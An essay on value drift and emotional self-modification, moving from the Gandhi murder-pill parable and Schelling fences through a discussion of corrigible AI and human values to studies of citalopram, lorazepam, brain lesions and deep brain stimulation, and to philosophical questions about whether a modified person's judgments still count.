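After careful thought, the original Gandhi might accept at most five pills, because 95% of his old pacifism is the lowest level at which he feels sure of himself. But the 95% Gandhi decides about the sixth pill, and he minds violence slightly less and finds 90% acceptable. If every Gandhi is comfortable with a successor 5% more murderous than himself, the process ends with him killing people in the streets of Delhi.

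The slide happens only if Gandhi judges each new pill by how much it would change him from who he is now. The 95% Gandhi has lost some reluctance to kill, but he remembers why he picked 95%. He could still reason that he set the limit for exactly this moment, and stop. People often judge changes by their current position, as when they raise their spending a little every year, but this isn't inevitable.

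Refusing the first pill would be safe, but it seems odd to turn down a million dollars over a change that people might never notice. Alexander's remedy is a fixed limit that Gandhi sets in advance. He calls it a *Schelling fence*, after *Schelling point*, which he uses for an arbitrary point that takes on special value as a dividing line. Gandhi could swear an oath to take only five pills. If he doesn't trust his oath, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. The 95% Gandhi will be eager to set up the same arrangement at 90%, but the first one already binds him.

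An oath might bind Gandhi, because the pills lower his reluctance to kill but, as far as the story goes, don't affect his honesty. Mara's device, by contrast, could remove the shame of breaking an oath. The friend's threat would stop Gandhi only if he valued his possessions more than the money from the remaining pills. After five pills he could still earn up to $95 million, and the historical Gandhi owned very little. Having the friend keep the remaining pills would be a better safeguard.

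Alexander finds the same pattern in his own evenings with the computer game *Civilization*. He means to stop at midnight, but when midnight comes, ten more minutes of play look very attractive and ten minutes of lost sleep seem minor. He plays until 12:10, when the same reasoning applies again. The passing of time is enough to change his choice without any pill, because he values the next few minutes far more than any later ones. If he has settled on midnight early in the evening, he can see the choice as one between stopping now and probably playing all night. Midnight works well because it is a round number, and 12:10 would be harder to defend. A device with a scale from 1 to 100 has few such natural stopping points besides its ends and the setting the person was born with.

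### Dai's question about a basin of attraction

A *basin of attraction* is the set of starting points from which a process ends up in the same place, like the slopes from which rain drains into one lake. In the toy model with *r* below *k*, the basin around full concern contains only the value 1, and anyone who slips slightly below it moves further away. With *r* at or above *k*, every starting point leads back to 1. The same person with the same device can therefore be in either situation, depending on her surroundings.

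In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), Dai asks which situation humanity is in. His question came out of an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who proposed building AI that is *corrigible*, roughly meaning that it wants to serve its overseer's preferences and to have its mistakes about them corrected. Such an AI needn't understand those preferences perfectly at the start, because its understanding will keep improving. Dai replied that the overseer may be mistaken as well. If people's current preferences are a distorted version of their true ones, the AI and the overseer together will arrive at those true preferences only if human values also tend to correct themselves.

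Dai lists several distortions that might prevent this. People may put too much weight on the ideology of their day. They may reward moral certainty with status, or surround themselves with advisers who agree with them, which makes the first mistake harder to discover. They may also be innocently careless about new things, including which exotic experiences are safe and which changes to make to themselves. Mara is careless in this last way, but her device could also produce the second distortion by removing the discomfort that makes a person listen to criticism.

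One person who replied guessed that the basin is broad if people are careful enough, which would make it wide in some directions and narrow in others. Someone with badly mistaken opinions but good habits of learning could recover, because good habits can remove errors faster than new ones arrive. Damage to those habits would be much harder to repair. Mara's case fits this well, since losing a particular belief about her father does her less lasting harm than losing the feeling that prompts her to question her beliefs. Dai was not reassured, because he estimated that at most about three people in the world were working full time on such questions in relation to AI.

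Another reply considered that there might be several stable end states. People and their AI systems could move by steps that each looked reasonable to everyone alive at the time and arrive somewhere that we would find appalling. The commenter suggested a test for telling damage from progress. If a modification leaves people unable to survive as hunter-gatherers, it has damaged them, and others should trust their values much less. Niven's pleasure addicts fail this test. Mara passes, at least on her own, because she could gather roots as well without guilt as with it. A whole band of people without guilt might do badly at sharing food, so whether they would pass depends on how groups hold together and is not obvious.

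So Dai's question remains open, and it may not have a single answer. Human values could be fairly robust against bad arguments but still be fragile when people can directly switch their own emotions on or off.

### When turning feelings down, or up, is harmless

People have always adjusted their emotions. A reader of Schwitzgebel's account gave the example of dental patients, who suppress enough of their fear to stay in the chair. He suggested that the wish to adjust ourselves has no natural point of satisfaction because it never needed one. The brain limited how much we could adjust, and Bakker's story removes that limit.

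The philosopher Chandra Sripada's account of ordinary self-control helps explain the limit. He describes self-control as a series of small mental actions, each of which regulates a brief response, such as the moment when a craving seizes a person's attention. On this account, a patient in the chair deals with her fear one surge at a time, and when she stops making the effort, any fear that still has a cause returns. Ordinary self-control therefore has a large *r* of its own. The device differs mainly in that its effect lasts without further effort.

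Too much control can be as bad as too little fear. One of Mandik's prisoners turns his willpower up almost to 100 and then decides on a whim to walk across North America, though he has no proper shoes. With ordinary willpower, he would have gone home on the first day. Instead he keeps walking despite blisters and a sprained ankle, and he bleeds to death after reaching the far side.

Feelings can also run away by growing stronger. An angry person may become too angry to want to calm down, and the same reader thought that zealots might be caught in such a loop, with emotion shutting down the thinking that would have restrained it. Guilt can do something similar on a small scale. Mara may put off phoning her father because the call will make her feel guilty, and each week she waits, she has more to feel guilty about. Turning her guilt down by a third for one evening might get her to phone. Schwitzgebel's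 cycle is a reason to worry about dampening that leads to more dampening, but hers would stop once she had made the call.

Scarantino, in *Exploring the Roles of Emotions in Self-Control*, argues against "divided mind" accounts, which set reason and emotion against each other and define self-control as a victory for reason. He thinks emotions can help self-control as much as they hinder it, so self-control takes skill in recruiting the right emotion at the right time. This supports both sides of the argument about Mara's device, because it is an excellent tool for recruiting emotions but can also remove the ones she would have recruited.

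### Choosing desires from scratch

*Reasons To Be Cheerful* (Egan, 1997) describes a man who lacks the starting point that all these cases share. At twelve, the narrator, Mark, has a brain tumour that floods him with a chemical signal for happiness, so he beams while his parents weep. The treatment cures the tumour but kills the brain cells that let him feel pleasure, and he spends eighteen years in a misery that nothing can relieve. Then a surgeon fills the gaps with an artificial network based on the brains of 4,000 dead men, and Mark wakes up loving everything that any of those men loved. He rates every piece of music at least 18 out of 20 and finds every face beautiful.

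Mark finds this joy meaningless, because none of it is his, and he asks the surgeon to switch the network off. She instead offers him controls over what he enjoys. He can now lower his pleasure in a piece by Beethoven from 19 to 10 by imagining a red slider moving to the left. He has to decide what to like with hardly any existing likings to guide him, so he relies on prudence. He chooses to crave fruit, to be content with a lean body that he could achieve, and to enjoy running, though never so much that the pleasure would hide an injury. He also takes two rules from his memories of his childhood self, not to deceive himself and not to hurt anyone.

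The runaway loop appears when he tries to be attracted to one person more than to others. He turns all his interest in people down to 3 or 4, then slowly raises it while a stranger browses in the bookshop where he works. The higher the settings go, the more he wants to raise them. He gets through this because he set limits on the sliders in advance and keeps to them. He had also promised himself not to approach her, but he breaks that promise within minutes, as soon as she reaches the counter.

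Mark is in some ways better placed than Mara. He has known both false happiness and false despair, so he distrusts the extremes, and the network left him able to feel fear and sorrow. He is worse placed because he has no earlier adult self whose judgment he could try to respect. The feelings he chooses also begin to make him less willing to change them. Once he loves the woman, Julia, he wonders whether the love is real if he could abolish it at will, though it may be strong enough to keep him from wanting to. A feeling like that works against Schwitzgebel's cycle, at least while it is strong.

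Julia leaves him after she has had time to think about the 4,000 dead men. He knows several ways to make himself happy about it in seconds, but he sits on the floor while his dinner burns and doesn't touch the controls.

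## What altered brains show about altered judgments

Drugs, electrodes and injuries change people's emotions, though nobody has sliders like Mark's. Researchers have asked some of the people affected to judge right and wrong. Their answers bear on two claims behind Mara's story: that changing an emotion changes a person's moral judgments, and that the person notices nothing odd about the new ones.

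### Citalopram and the innocent victim

In 2010 the neuroscientist Molly Crockett and three colleagues published an experiment with citalopram, a common antidepressant that increases the effect of serotonin, one of the brain's chemical messengers. In the design outlined by NEJM Clinician, twenty-four healthy volunteers took citalopram, a placebo and atomoxetine, a drug that acts on a different messenger, in separate sessions. Neither they nor the experimenters knew which they were taking. The volunteers then judged dilemmas, such as whether someone may kill an innocent person to save five others. According to the abstract, quoted in Bownds (2010), citalopram made people more likely to call the harmful act forbidden, but only where the harm was emotionally salient. The usual example of such a harm is pushing a man off a bridge, as opposed to throwing a switch that diverts a runaway train towards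 him.

The volunteers also played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. They rejected fewer unfair offers on citalopram. Crockett's team attributed both results to a stronger aversion to harming people, since a rejection costs the other player money. The effects were larger in volunteers who scored high on empathy.

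It is hard to say whether citalopram made the participants better judges. They became less willing to sacrifice an innocent person, which sounds like an improvement, and less willing to penalise a greedy one, which may not be. The ethicists Harris and Chan went further and treated serotonin as a moral "de-enhancer". They asked whether Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who overpowered a terrorist on Flight 253, would have done so if he had been averse to harming people. *Normal Human Variation* contains a good reply. The experiment used imaginary dilemmas with innocent victims, and often with no agreed answer, so it tells us little about cases like Schuringa's. He faced no dilemma, and the passengers who stayed in their seats did so because they were afraid, not because they thought it would be wrong to stop the terrorist.

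### Paying to spare a stranger

Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, replaced the imaginary killings with real but minor pain. They first adjusted an electric shock to the wrist until each participant found it mildly painful. The participant then made 172 choices between less money with fewer shocks and more money with more shocks. The participant always received the money, but the shocks went to the participant in half the choices and to an anonymous stranger in the other half. At the end, the experimenters carried out one choice, which a computer picked from all 172.

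In one study, 89 people took either 30 mg of citalopram or a placebo. In the other, 86 people took either 150 mg of levodopa or a placebo. Levodopa is a standard treatment for Parkinson's disease and raises the level of dopamine, another messenger.

The researchers described each person's choices with a simple formula. Leaving out a term for the extra weight people give to losses, it is:

value of the more painful option = (1 − κ) × extra money − κ × extra shocks

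The number κ (kappa) measures aversion to harm. A person with a κ of 0 will accept any number of shocks for a profit, and a person with a κ close to 1 will give up a lot of money to avoid a single shock. Each participant has one κ for their own pain and another for the stranger's. A participant is undecided when the extra money per shock equals κ/(1 − κ), so a rise in κ from 0.25 to 0.4 would double the price they put on a shock. The full formula predicted about 85% of the choices correctly.

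In the first study, people on the placebo priced a shock to themselves at 35p and a shock to the stranger at 44p. People on citalopram priced them at 60p and 73p. Crockett and colleagues call this nearly a doubling, but the rises are about 70%, which is still a large effect for one dose. Over the whole session, people on citalopram chose about 30 fewer shocks for themselves and 35 fewer for the stranger.

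Levodopa had a different, weaker effect. Most people in the placebo groups cared more about the stranger's pain than about their own, and would pay on average an extra 10p per shock to spare the stranger. On levodopa that gap was no longer clear, and people gave the stranger about ten more shocks over the session. The statistical support for this is modest. A direct test of whether the two drugs affected the gap differently was inconclusive, so citalopram may affect it too.

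The participants couldn't tell whether they had taken a drug or a placebo. Neither drug changed how much a shock hurt, and on 16 scales of how participants felt, no difference remained after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. A person on citalopram would therefore have had little reason to suspect that the orange juice they drank three hours earlier had affected the price they put on a stranger's pain. This is the closest laboratory counterpart to Mara's honest "yes" on Friday, although the drug had the opposite effect, making people more careful about hurting others.

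All the participants were healthy and between 18 and 35, and each took a single dose. Crockett and colleagues warn that the drugs probably act differently in patients.

### Sedatives, heart drugs and a hormone

If citalopram makes people more reluctant to do harm, a drug that calms them might make them less reluctant. Martinez, Chou and colleagues tested the anxiety drug lorazepam in *Negative emotionality downregulation affects moral choice but not moral judgement of harm* (2024). Forty-one volunteers took half a milligram on one day and a placebo on another. They accepted harm by direct physical contact in 34% of the dilemmas when on the placebo and 40% when on lorazepam. This agreed with an earlier experiment by Perkins and colleagues.

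For indirect harm, such as throwing a switch, acceptance fell instead, from 64% to 48%. This drop is more than twice as large as the 7-point rise, but it was not statistically significant, probably because each session included only five such dilemmas. The rise therefore deserves some caution too, although it is based on twice as many dilemmas.

A second study, with 31 other people, asked whether the participant or someone else may do the harmful thing. Lorazepam had a larger effect when the question was about the participant's own action. If that holds up in larger groups, it suggests a practical way to check Mara's judgment. Her friend could describe a colleague who had not visited his father since the spring and ask what she thought of him. Mara might judge the colleague much as she used to, and then have to explain why her own case was different.

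However, calming people does not always make them more willing to accept harm. Martinez and colleagues cite earlier work in which propranolol, a heart drug that slows the pulse and lowers emotional arousal, made people *less* willing to accept harm for a greater good. The idea that less emotion makes people more ruthless cannot account for the effects of both drugs.

*Oxytocin, but not vasopressin, decreases willingness to harm others* reports an experiment on guilt itself, in which 180 adults took a nasal spray containing one of the two hormones or a placebo. Oxytocin increased the guilt and shame they reported when they considered harming someone deliberately, but not accidentally, so the effect was fairly selective. It also made them less willing to accept deliberate harm for a greater good. In effect, oxytocin did the opposite of Mara's device, which reduces guilt, and the participants'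 judgments changed as her story would predict.

### Weeks and years on an antidepressant

Many people take antidepressants for years, and a common complaint is *emotional blunting*, a weakening of both good and bad feelings. De las Cuevas (2026), in *Emotional Blunting During Antidepressant Treatment*, puts the usual estimates at 40% to more than 60% of patients. About 60% of the 1,829 users in one survey reported it, as did 71% of the 953 users in a later one. These figures could be too high, because people who feel numb may be more inclined to answer a survey about side effects. *Prevalence of emotional blunting and its association with childhood adverse experiences* cites rates from 25% to 91% in studies that used the same questionnaire. The rates differ partly because some researchers counted answers to one screening question and others applied a cut-off score.

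Depression also flattens feeling, so the drug is not the only possible cause of the numbness. *Emotional Blunting in Hong Kong Patients with Major Depressive Disorder* reports that about 56% of patients blamed their depression for the numbness, while 45% thought their medication was harming their emotions.

Trials in healthy people avoid this confusion. In *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity*, Langley, Armand and colleagues (2023) gave escitalopram, a close relative of citalopram, to 32 people for at least three weeks and a placebo to 34 others. The drug made people less responsive to rewards and penalties in two learning tasks, according to the review *SSRIs*. In *Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram*, 32 people on the drug learned less from punishment than 32 on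 a placebo. The two studies used such similar doses, durations and matching that they probably share volunteers, so they should not count as independent confirmations.

Reduced learning from punishment matters for Bakker's argument because he thinks people need the pain of social failure to find out what works. Someone who learns less from punishment might take longer to discover that a joke has hurt a friend. But the volunteers were learning a laboratory task, and nobody has shown that the result carries over to friendships.

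Patients' opinions of blunting differ widely. De las Cuevas describes some who feel less like themselves and others who are glad of the relief, and notes that the same person may welcome the numbness in a crisis and resent it a year later. The Hong Kong paper describes a study in which more than a third of the patients had stopped their antidepressant or were considering it. This counts against the idea that we can safely assume altered evaluators approve of the alteration. Blunted patients can remember what they used to feel and want it back. Their feelings have all weakened, whereas Mara has lost only guilt, which people seldom miss.

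Doctors can also misread the change. A doctor who mistakes numbness for leftover depression may raise the dose, which can make the numbness worse. Schwitzgebel worried about a feedback loop in which people turn down their own feelings. Here a careful doctor could do it for them by following a cue that the drug had made unreliable.

### When injury removes guilt

Drugs weaken an emotion for hours or months, but damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the brain behind the forehead, can permanently remove much of a person's guilt, shame and compassion. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, tested six people who had such damage as adults, four from a burst blood vessel and two from the removal of a tumour. A clinical psychologist who did not know the study's purpose rated five of the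 six as severely impaired in empathy, embarrassment and guilt, based mainly on their families' reports. The six patients had generally intact intelligence and normal mood. People with such damage can usually still state their society's moral rules.

These six, twelve people with damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve people with none read 50 short scenarios. Eighteen had no moral content, 11 involved indirect harm, and 21 involved what the researchers called personal harm. Koenigs and colleagues then divided the personal scenarios by how much the two comparison groups had agreed about them:

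| Type of scenario | Number | How the six patients answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No moral content | 18 | Like the others |
| Indirect harm | 11 | Like the others |
| Personal harm, near-total agreement | 8 | All said no, like the others |
| Personal harm, disagreement | 13 | Said yes more often than the others in every scenario |

An example of the third type is abandoning a baby to avoid the trouble of raising it, and an example of the fourth is smothering a baby to save a number of people. The patients' odds of saying yes to the fourth type were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the other injured group. If a healthy person had a 50% chance of saying yes, a patient would have an 82% chance.

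Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients fall back on explicit rules. The rules against harming people and in favour of saving as many as possible give the same answer in the case of the abandoned baby. They conflict in the case of the smothered baby, and most people settle the conflict partly by their horror at the act. The patients feel less horror, so they give more weight to the number of lives saved.

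Six patients is a small sample, and the difference from the healthy group only just reached statistical significance. But other teams have found the same pattern. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* lists two more groups of patients who were more willing than other people to accept harm for a greater good. It also cites work by Moretto and colleagues, who measured sweating, a sign of emotional arousal. Healthy people who sweated more at a dilemma were less likely to accept the harm, while the patients showed no such response before accepting it.

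Damage elsewhere in the brain can shift moral judgments in the opposite direction. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, studied people with damage to the hippocampus, a region essential for memory. These patients rejected harming even one person more often than healthy people did, and their skin responses indicated greater emotional arousal.

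The ventromedial patients also reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game more often than other people, even though this means giving up money. They apparently do so out of anger, which suggests that they are not simply cold. *The role of social cognition in decision making* notes a difference between the tasks, since the game involved real money, whereas nobody had to act on the dilemmas. The dilemmas also ended with a question of the form "Would you … in order to …?", which a person may answer by predicting what they would do or by saying what they approve of.

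It is hard to say whether the patients' verdicts on the 13 contested scenarios are wrong, because healthy people also disagreed about them and some philosophers would side with the patients. A later finding is more troubling. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, people with ventromedial damage tend to judge acts by their outcomes and neglect what the person intended. Suppose a man puts what he believes is poison into a colleague's coffee, but it is sugar. Someone who considers only the outcome would see that no harm was done. That judgment leaves out the man's intention, which nearly everyone, including most people who care about outcomes, would want to know before deciding whether to trust him again, so it reflects missing information more than a choice between reasonable moral theories.

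### A patient who was either lucid or mobile

*Deep brain stimulation*, unlike a brain injury, which is permanent, can be turned up, down or off. Surgeons implant thin electrodes that deliver small electrical pulses to a chosen region of the brain. The procedure is an established treatment for the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease.

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old Dutchman who was admitted to hospital in a manic state after three years of brain stimulation for advanced Parkinson's disease. His behaviour was chaotic, he had grandiose ideas and he had run up serious debts. A mood-stabilising drug didn't help. When the doctors adjusted the stimulator, his mood became normal and he regained his insight and judgment, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed. They looked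 for a setting that would control both the mania and the Parkinson's symptoms but found none.

Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, explain that as the patient's disease advanced, the gap narrowed between stimulation settings too weak to help him move and settings that disinhibited him. In the end he could live in a nursing home with a clear mind and a body that hardly moved, or on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to walk and look after himself.

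The doctors had to decide whether to ask the patient with the stimulation on or off. They judged him competent when it was off, so they asked him then. He chose stimulation and the psychiatric ward, and was legally committed there in accordance with his wishes.

It made sense to ask the man while he was unstimulated, because he could then understand both futures and compare them. But his choice meant spending the rest of his life in a state in which his doctors would not accept his decisions. A patient who consents to an anaesthetic also agrees to enter such a state, but only for a few hours. Nor does the man's choice show that, when lucid, he approved of his manic judgments. He may have thought the debts as foolish as his doctors did, and accepted them so that he could walk.

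The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer raised another possibility, that the patient felt more authentically himself with the stimulator on and found life without it alienating. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* rightly calls this speculative, because it rests on her interpretation and not on anything the patient said. Because most people revise their idea of who they are after a divorce or the death of a spouse, Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert think the important question is whether the patient finds such a change disruptive or liberating. This test works well for someone who can compare the two conditions, as this man could, but it would have worked less well if the doctors had only asked him while he was manic.

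### Happiness at one to five volts

The German neurologist Matthis Synofzik met the opposite difficulty in a patient who wanted more stimulation than he needed. Synofzik and the co-authors Schlaepfer and Fins discussed the case in a 2012 article called *How Happy Is Too Happy?*, and Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* tells the story in detail. The patient was 33 and had severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. Surgeons had earlier placed electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, and his symptoms had improved. When he needed a new battery, Synofzik tried different voltages and asked him to rate his feelings from 1 to 10:

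| Voltage | Happiness | Anxiety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | about 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | none |
| 5 | ecstatic, "a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts the patient smiled broadly and compared the feeling to being high on drugs. He and Synofzik settled on 3 volts, where both his happiness and his anxiety were close to normal. The next day he asked for a higher setting because he wanted to be a little happier in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, arguing that people need room for their mood to rise and fall with events. The patient gave in and went home at 3 volts. After a while he stopped coming to his check-ups, and the doctors lost track of him.

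Synofzik and his co-authors compared the stimulator to a heart pacemaker, which patients don't set for themselves. The journalist Lone Frank, who wrote the *Nautilus* article, objected that few people understand heart rhythms but everyone is an expert on their own mood. Her objection is stronger in this case than in many others, because the man asked for more happiness at 3 volts, when he was in a fairly ordinary mood and had a recent memory of what 4 volts was like. He had also complained of the 5-volt setting while he was on it, so his judgment still worked at least well enough for him to report that he had gone too far.

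Synofzik's reasons did not depend on judging the patient incompetent, however. He and his co-authors thought that raising happiness in this way was not necessarily unethical, but they had no evidence that it would benefit the patient, and the treatment was expensive. A few days of ratings could not supply that evidence, because they would show only that the patient felt happier, which nobody doubted, and not whether he could still tell when a friend was annoyed with him or a job was going badly.

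Another psychiatrist faced the same question when a woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder felt very happy under stimulation, although her symptoms had not improved at all. The psychiatrist ended the treatment on the ground that making people happy is not a doctor's job. The woman judged the treatment a success even though it had failed by the clinic's standard.

Letting patients control their own stimulation has gone badly at least once. *Nautilus* describes a case from the journal *Pain* in 1986, in which doctors gave an American woman an electrode for chronic pain and a device to stimulate herself. She found the stimulation erotic, turned it up almost to full power and pressed the button for whole days at a time. Over two years she lost interest in her husband and children, often didn't wash, and several times gave herself an irregular heartbeat. She developed an open sore on the finger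 that adjusted the current. Her family finally pushed her to get help. This looks like a real version of the runaway loop in the stories, including the rescue by people whose own emotions were unaltered. But the intense pleasure seems to have been the cause, and the case does not show whether caring less about her family led her to press the button more or resulted from pressing it.

The electrode's position also matters. The neurologist Helen Mayberg, who treats depression by stimulating a small area involved in sadness, told Frank that patients with electrodes in the reward system would end up demanding more and more current. The psychiatrist Thomas Schlaepfer, one of Synofzik's co-authors, stimulates a nearby bundle of fibres in that system. He replied that his team had never seen even mild mania from stimulation there, and that the worst effect of too much current was a tingling like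 that of too much coffee.

### Habits that patients may not see as symptoms

The family of the woman with the button noticed the change in her, but other changes can look like a new hobby. Dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine and treat Parkinson's disease or restless legs, lead some patients to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. Doctors who prescribe them are advised to ask directly about new urges, because patients may not recognise the urges as abnormal. A retired man who takes one of these drugs for stiff hands may take up online poker and never connect the two. He can explain why he enjoys the game, and he may think his wife objects only because she dislikes cards.

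Stimulation can cause similar trouble. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* recounts the case of a 64-year-old man who, two days after surgery, attacked hospital staff and his own family and tried to steal electric wires and bath towels. His doctors found that the aggression varied with the strength of the stimulation, and they controlled it with a moderate dose of an antipsychotic. The same paper mentions pathological gambling among Parkinson's patients with stimulators. *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, a systematic review, lists mania, depression, anxiety and hypersexuality among the disorders that doctors have seen after stimulating the subthalamic nucleus, the most common target in Parkinson's disease.

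But deep brain stimulation can also help. Mednet's *DBS bij patiënten met Parkinson en gedragsproblemen* reports that stimulation reduced the behavioural side effects of Parkinson's medication in the EARLYSTIM trial. It may therefore have brought some patients' judgment closer to what it was before they started the medication.

These cases fit the second claim behind Mara's story better than the antidepressant surveys do. Many people find numbness unpleasant enough to notice and complain about, but a new craving makes giving in to it seem reasonable. The obvious remedy is to ask someone else. The wife who dislikes cards may have noticed the change months before her husband would.

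### How far adjustable mood had come by 2026

The tools now in use are far cruder than Mandik's sliders. A stimulator has settings for current and timing but none for a specific emotion such as guilt. Even finding an effect on mood takes some luck. *Deep brain stimulation programming for intractable obsessive–compulsive disorder* reports that two thirds of electrode contacts produce no notable effect on mood or smiling.

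When stimulation does affect mood, it can act very quickly. In 2003 Mayberg and the surgeon Andres Lozano tested an electrode in a former nurse with severe depression, and at 6 volts she suddenly felt a great calm, like seeing the first shoots of spring. The feeling vanished as soon as they turned the current off. Lasting relief came over months, and Mayberg says it had nothing to do with euphoria. In a later group of 20 patients with electrodes in the same area, 12 had responded after six months.

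In 2017, Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert wrote that obsessive-compulsive disorder was the only psychiatric condition for which doctors internationally recognised deep brain stimulation as a treatment, and that its use for depression, addiction or anorexia was still experimental. Frank put the price of a system at $20,000, with another $50,000 to $100,000 for the operation and hospital care. Patients depend on a doctor to change the settings, whereas anyone can stop taking a pill. This limits their freedom, but it also gives them the outside control that Mara would have to arrange with her sister.

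The newest systems make some of the adjustments that patients and doctors would otherwise make. They record brain activity and deliver pulses only when that activity indicates a need. SmartHealth's *Elektroden geven prikkel als brein er zelf om vraagt* (2025) reports that in January 2025 Amsterdam UMC became the first hospital in the world to use this method on a patient outside a study. The method was designed for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease. Tremor is a much easier target than sadness because everyone agrees that less tremor is better. A system that reduced sadness whenever it detected it would need a rule for situations where sadness is appropriate, such as funerals.

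Focused ultrasound might one day make such control common, because it can reach deep parts of the brain through the skull without surgery. Researchers have used it to alter mood in small laboratory experiments, but a device that people could safely adjust at home is still a long way off.

### How much of Bakker's argument survives the evidence

Bakker holds that changing ourselves changes our relation to all contexts at once. The patients of Koenigs and colleagues are a hard test of that claim, because most of them had lost nearly all their guilt, yet they answered 37 of the 50 scenarios much as other people did. The drugs had smaller effects, such as a few percentage points in one experiment and about 30p per shock in another. In these studies, verdicts shifted in particular directions and on particular kinds of question, which doesn't look like a general collapse of judgment or the random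 rankings that Dai expects outside the region where values make sense.

A shift also doesn't show that the new verdicts are worse. Citalopram made people less willing to harm someone with their own hands, and lorazepam made them more willing, so the two drugs can't both have moved people away from the right answer on the same dilemma. We can't tell which drug did by comparing them with the placebo groups, because those groups' answers show only how people judge with their usual brain chemistry. An outside check is possible when a verdict leaves out a relevant fact, such as the poisoner's intention, or when the person regrets it both with and without the alteration.

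The experiments may understate the damage. A written dilemma already specifies who will be hurt, how badly and by whom, and the reader only has to answer. Mara's guilt mattered largely before that point, because it made her notice that she hadn't seen her father since the spring. A person without guilt might give ordinary answers to every scenario and still never wonder whether to phone. Koenigs's patients gave the usual answers to most of the questions, yet their families, who lived with them, reported severe losses of empathy and guilt.

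## Whether the verdict of a modified evaluator still counts

On Friday Mara says her week without guilt was good, though on Sunday afternoon she might have called the same week bad. Whether Friday's verdict counts depends partly on whether verdicts *track* value or *constitute* it. If they track value, the week is good or bad whatever Mara says about it, just as the number of sweets in a jar is the same whatever anyone guesses. If they constitute value, her verdict makes the week good or bad, in the way that a buyer's "yes" closes a sale.

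The philosopher David Enoch illustrates the difference with a watch in *Why Idealize?* (2005), which Sobel quotes and tries to answer in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009). People have good reason to charge a watch's battery and clean its mechanism, because the time doesn't depend on the watch and a neglected watch may be wrong. But suppose a watch set the time, so that it was noon whenever the hands pointed to twelve. A flat battery couldn't make this watch wrong, because if it stopped at ten past four, the time would stay ten past four until somebody moved the hands.

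### Guilt as a detector and guilt as a source

If Mara's verdicts track value, then whether neglecting her father made the week worse doesn't depend on how she now feels about it. Guilt was one of the ways she could find out, so her "yes" on Friday is less reliable without it. John McDowell argues that imagining a world where people can't recognise goodness doesn't show that goodness is absent there, because a defender of objective values need not claim that value would influence the desires of people who can't recognise it. Mara's lack of guilt is therefore weak evidence that nothing was wrong with the week.

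This doesn't make Sunday's verdict correct, since an instrument can also be too sensitive. Some people feel guilty about taking a day off, and turning their guilt down might be like correcting a watch that runs fast. If verdicts track value, Mara's question has a right answer, but she still has to work out which of her two verdicts was closer to it. She could check a watch against the station clock, but she can check her guilt only against her other feelings, her reasoning and what other people think.

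Now suppose that her verdicts make things good or bad. On Sunday a week without a visit is bad because Mara minds it. By Friday she has stopped minding, so it is no longer bad, and she was right both times. The device changed whether it was bad without impairing her ability to judge it. She can still get facts wrong, for example by assuming that her father has company when he doesn't. Guilt was part of what used to make her check, so removing it can lead her into error even on this view, but only by leaving her ignorant of such facts.

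Most people probably hold each view about some things. In *The Case against Evaluative Realism*, López de Sa (2006) thinks that *The Simpsons* would no longer be funny if everyone's sense of humour changed so much that nobody was disposed to laugh at it, and that the same goes for what is tasty, sexy or cool. Cruelty seems different. In *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, Vallentyne (1995) imagines a change in the atmosphere that makes people approve of torture for fun. Almost everyone would say that the air had made people depraved, not that torture had become acceptable. López de Sa still rejects realism about values in general, but he admits that his case rests on intuitions and is not a refutation. Mara's guilt seems closer to the torture example than to the comedy, because whether her father is lonely doesn't depend on how she feels.

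The objection to Dai that a person's verdict can't be wrong if that person's values are the standard rested on the view that verdicts constitute value. One commenter asked how a value system could be misaligned with itself, and added that if it can fail to match an objective morality, AI should probably aim at that morality and not at anyone's personal values. The commenter also doubted that "arbitrary" was much of a criticism, since someone who holds a value for its own sake has no further reason for holding it.

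Dai thought that philosophical reasoning might settle whether an objective morality exists. He also said that people who don't care about the corruption of their values are probably making an error. But this assumes the point in dispute. If verdicts constitute value, people who sincerely don't care are mistaken only if the corruption conflicts with something else they value.

Another participant in the discussion posed a dilemma. If our values go wrong in ways we can never identify, the problem is hopeless. If we can identify those cases, then our true and complete values never go wrong, and an AI that modelled us accurately would be equally safe. Both this dilemma and the question about misalignment assume that the evaluator stays the same. But a value system can be misaligned with what it was five days ago, and Mara on Sunday may be able to identify a mistake that Mara on Friday cannot.

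### Judging from before, from after, or from both

The obvious reason to trust Mara's judgment on Sunday is that nobody has altered her yet. The Dutch doctors reasoned similarly when they questioned their patient with his stimulator off. But Mara has never lived without guilt and may be badly wrong about how that would change her. She might expect to become a monster and find that she only becomes forgetful.

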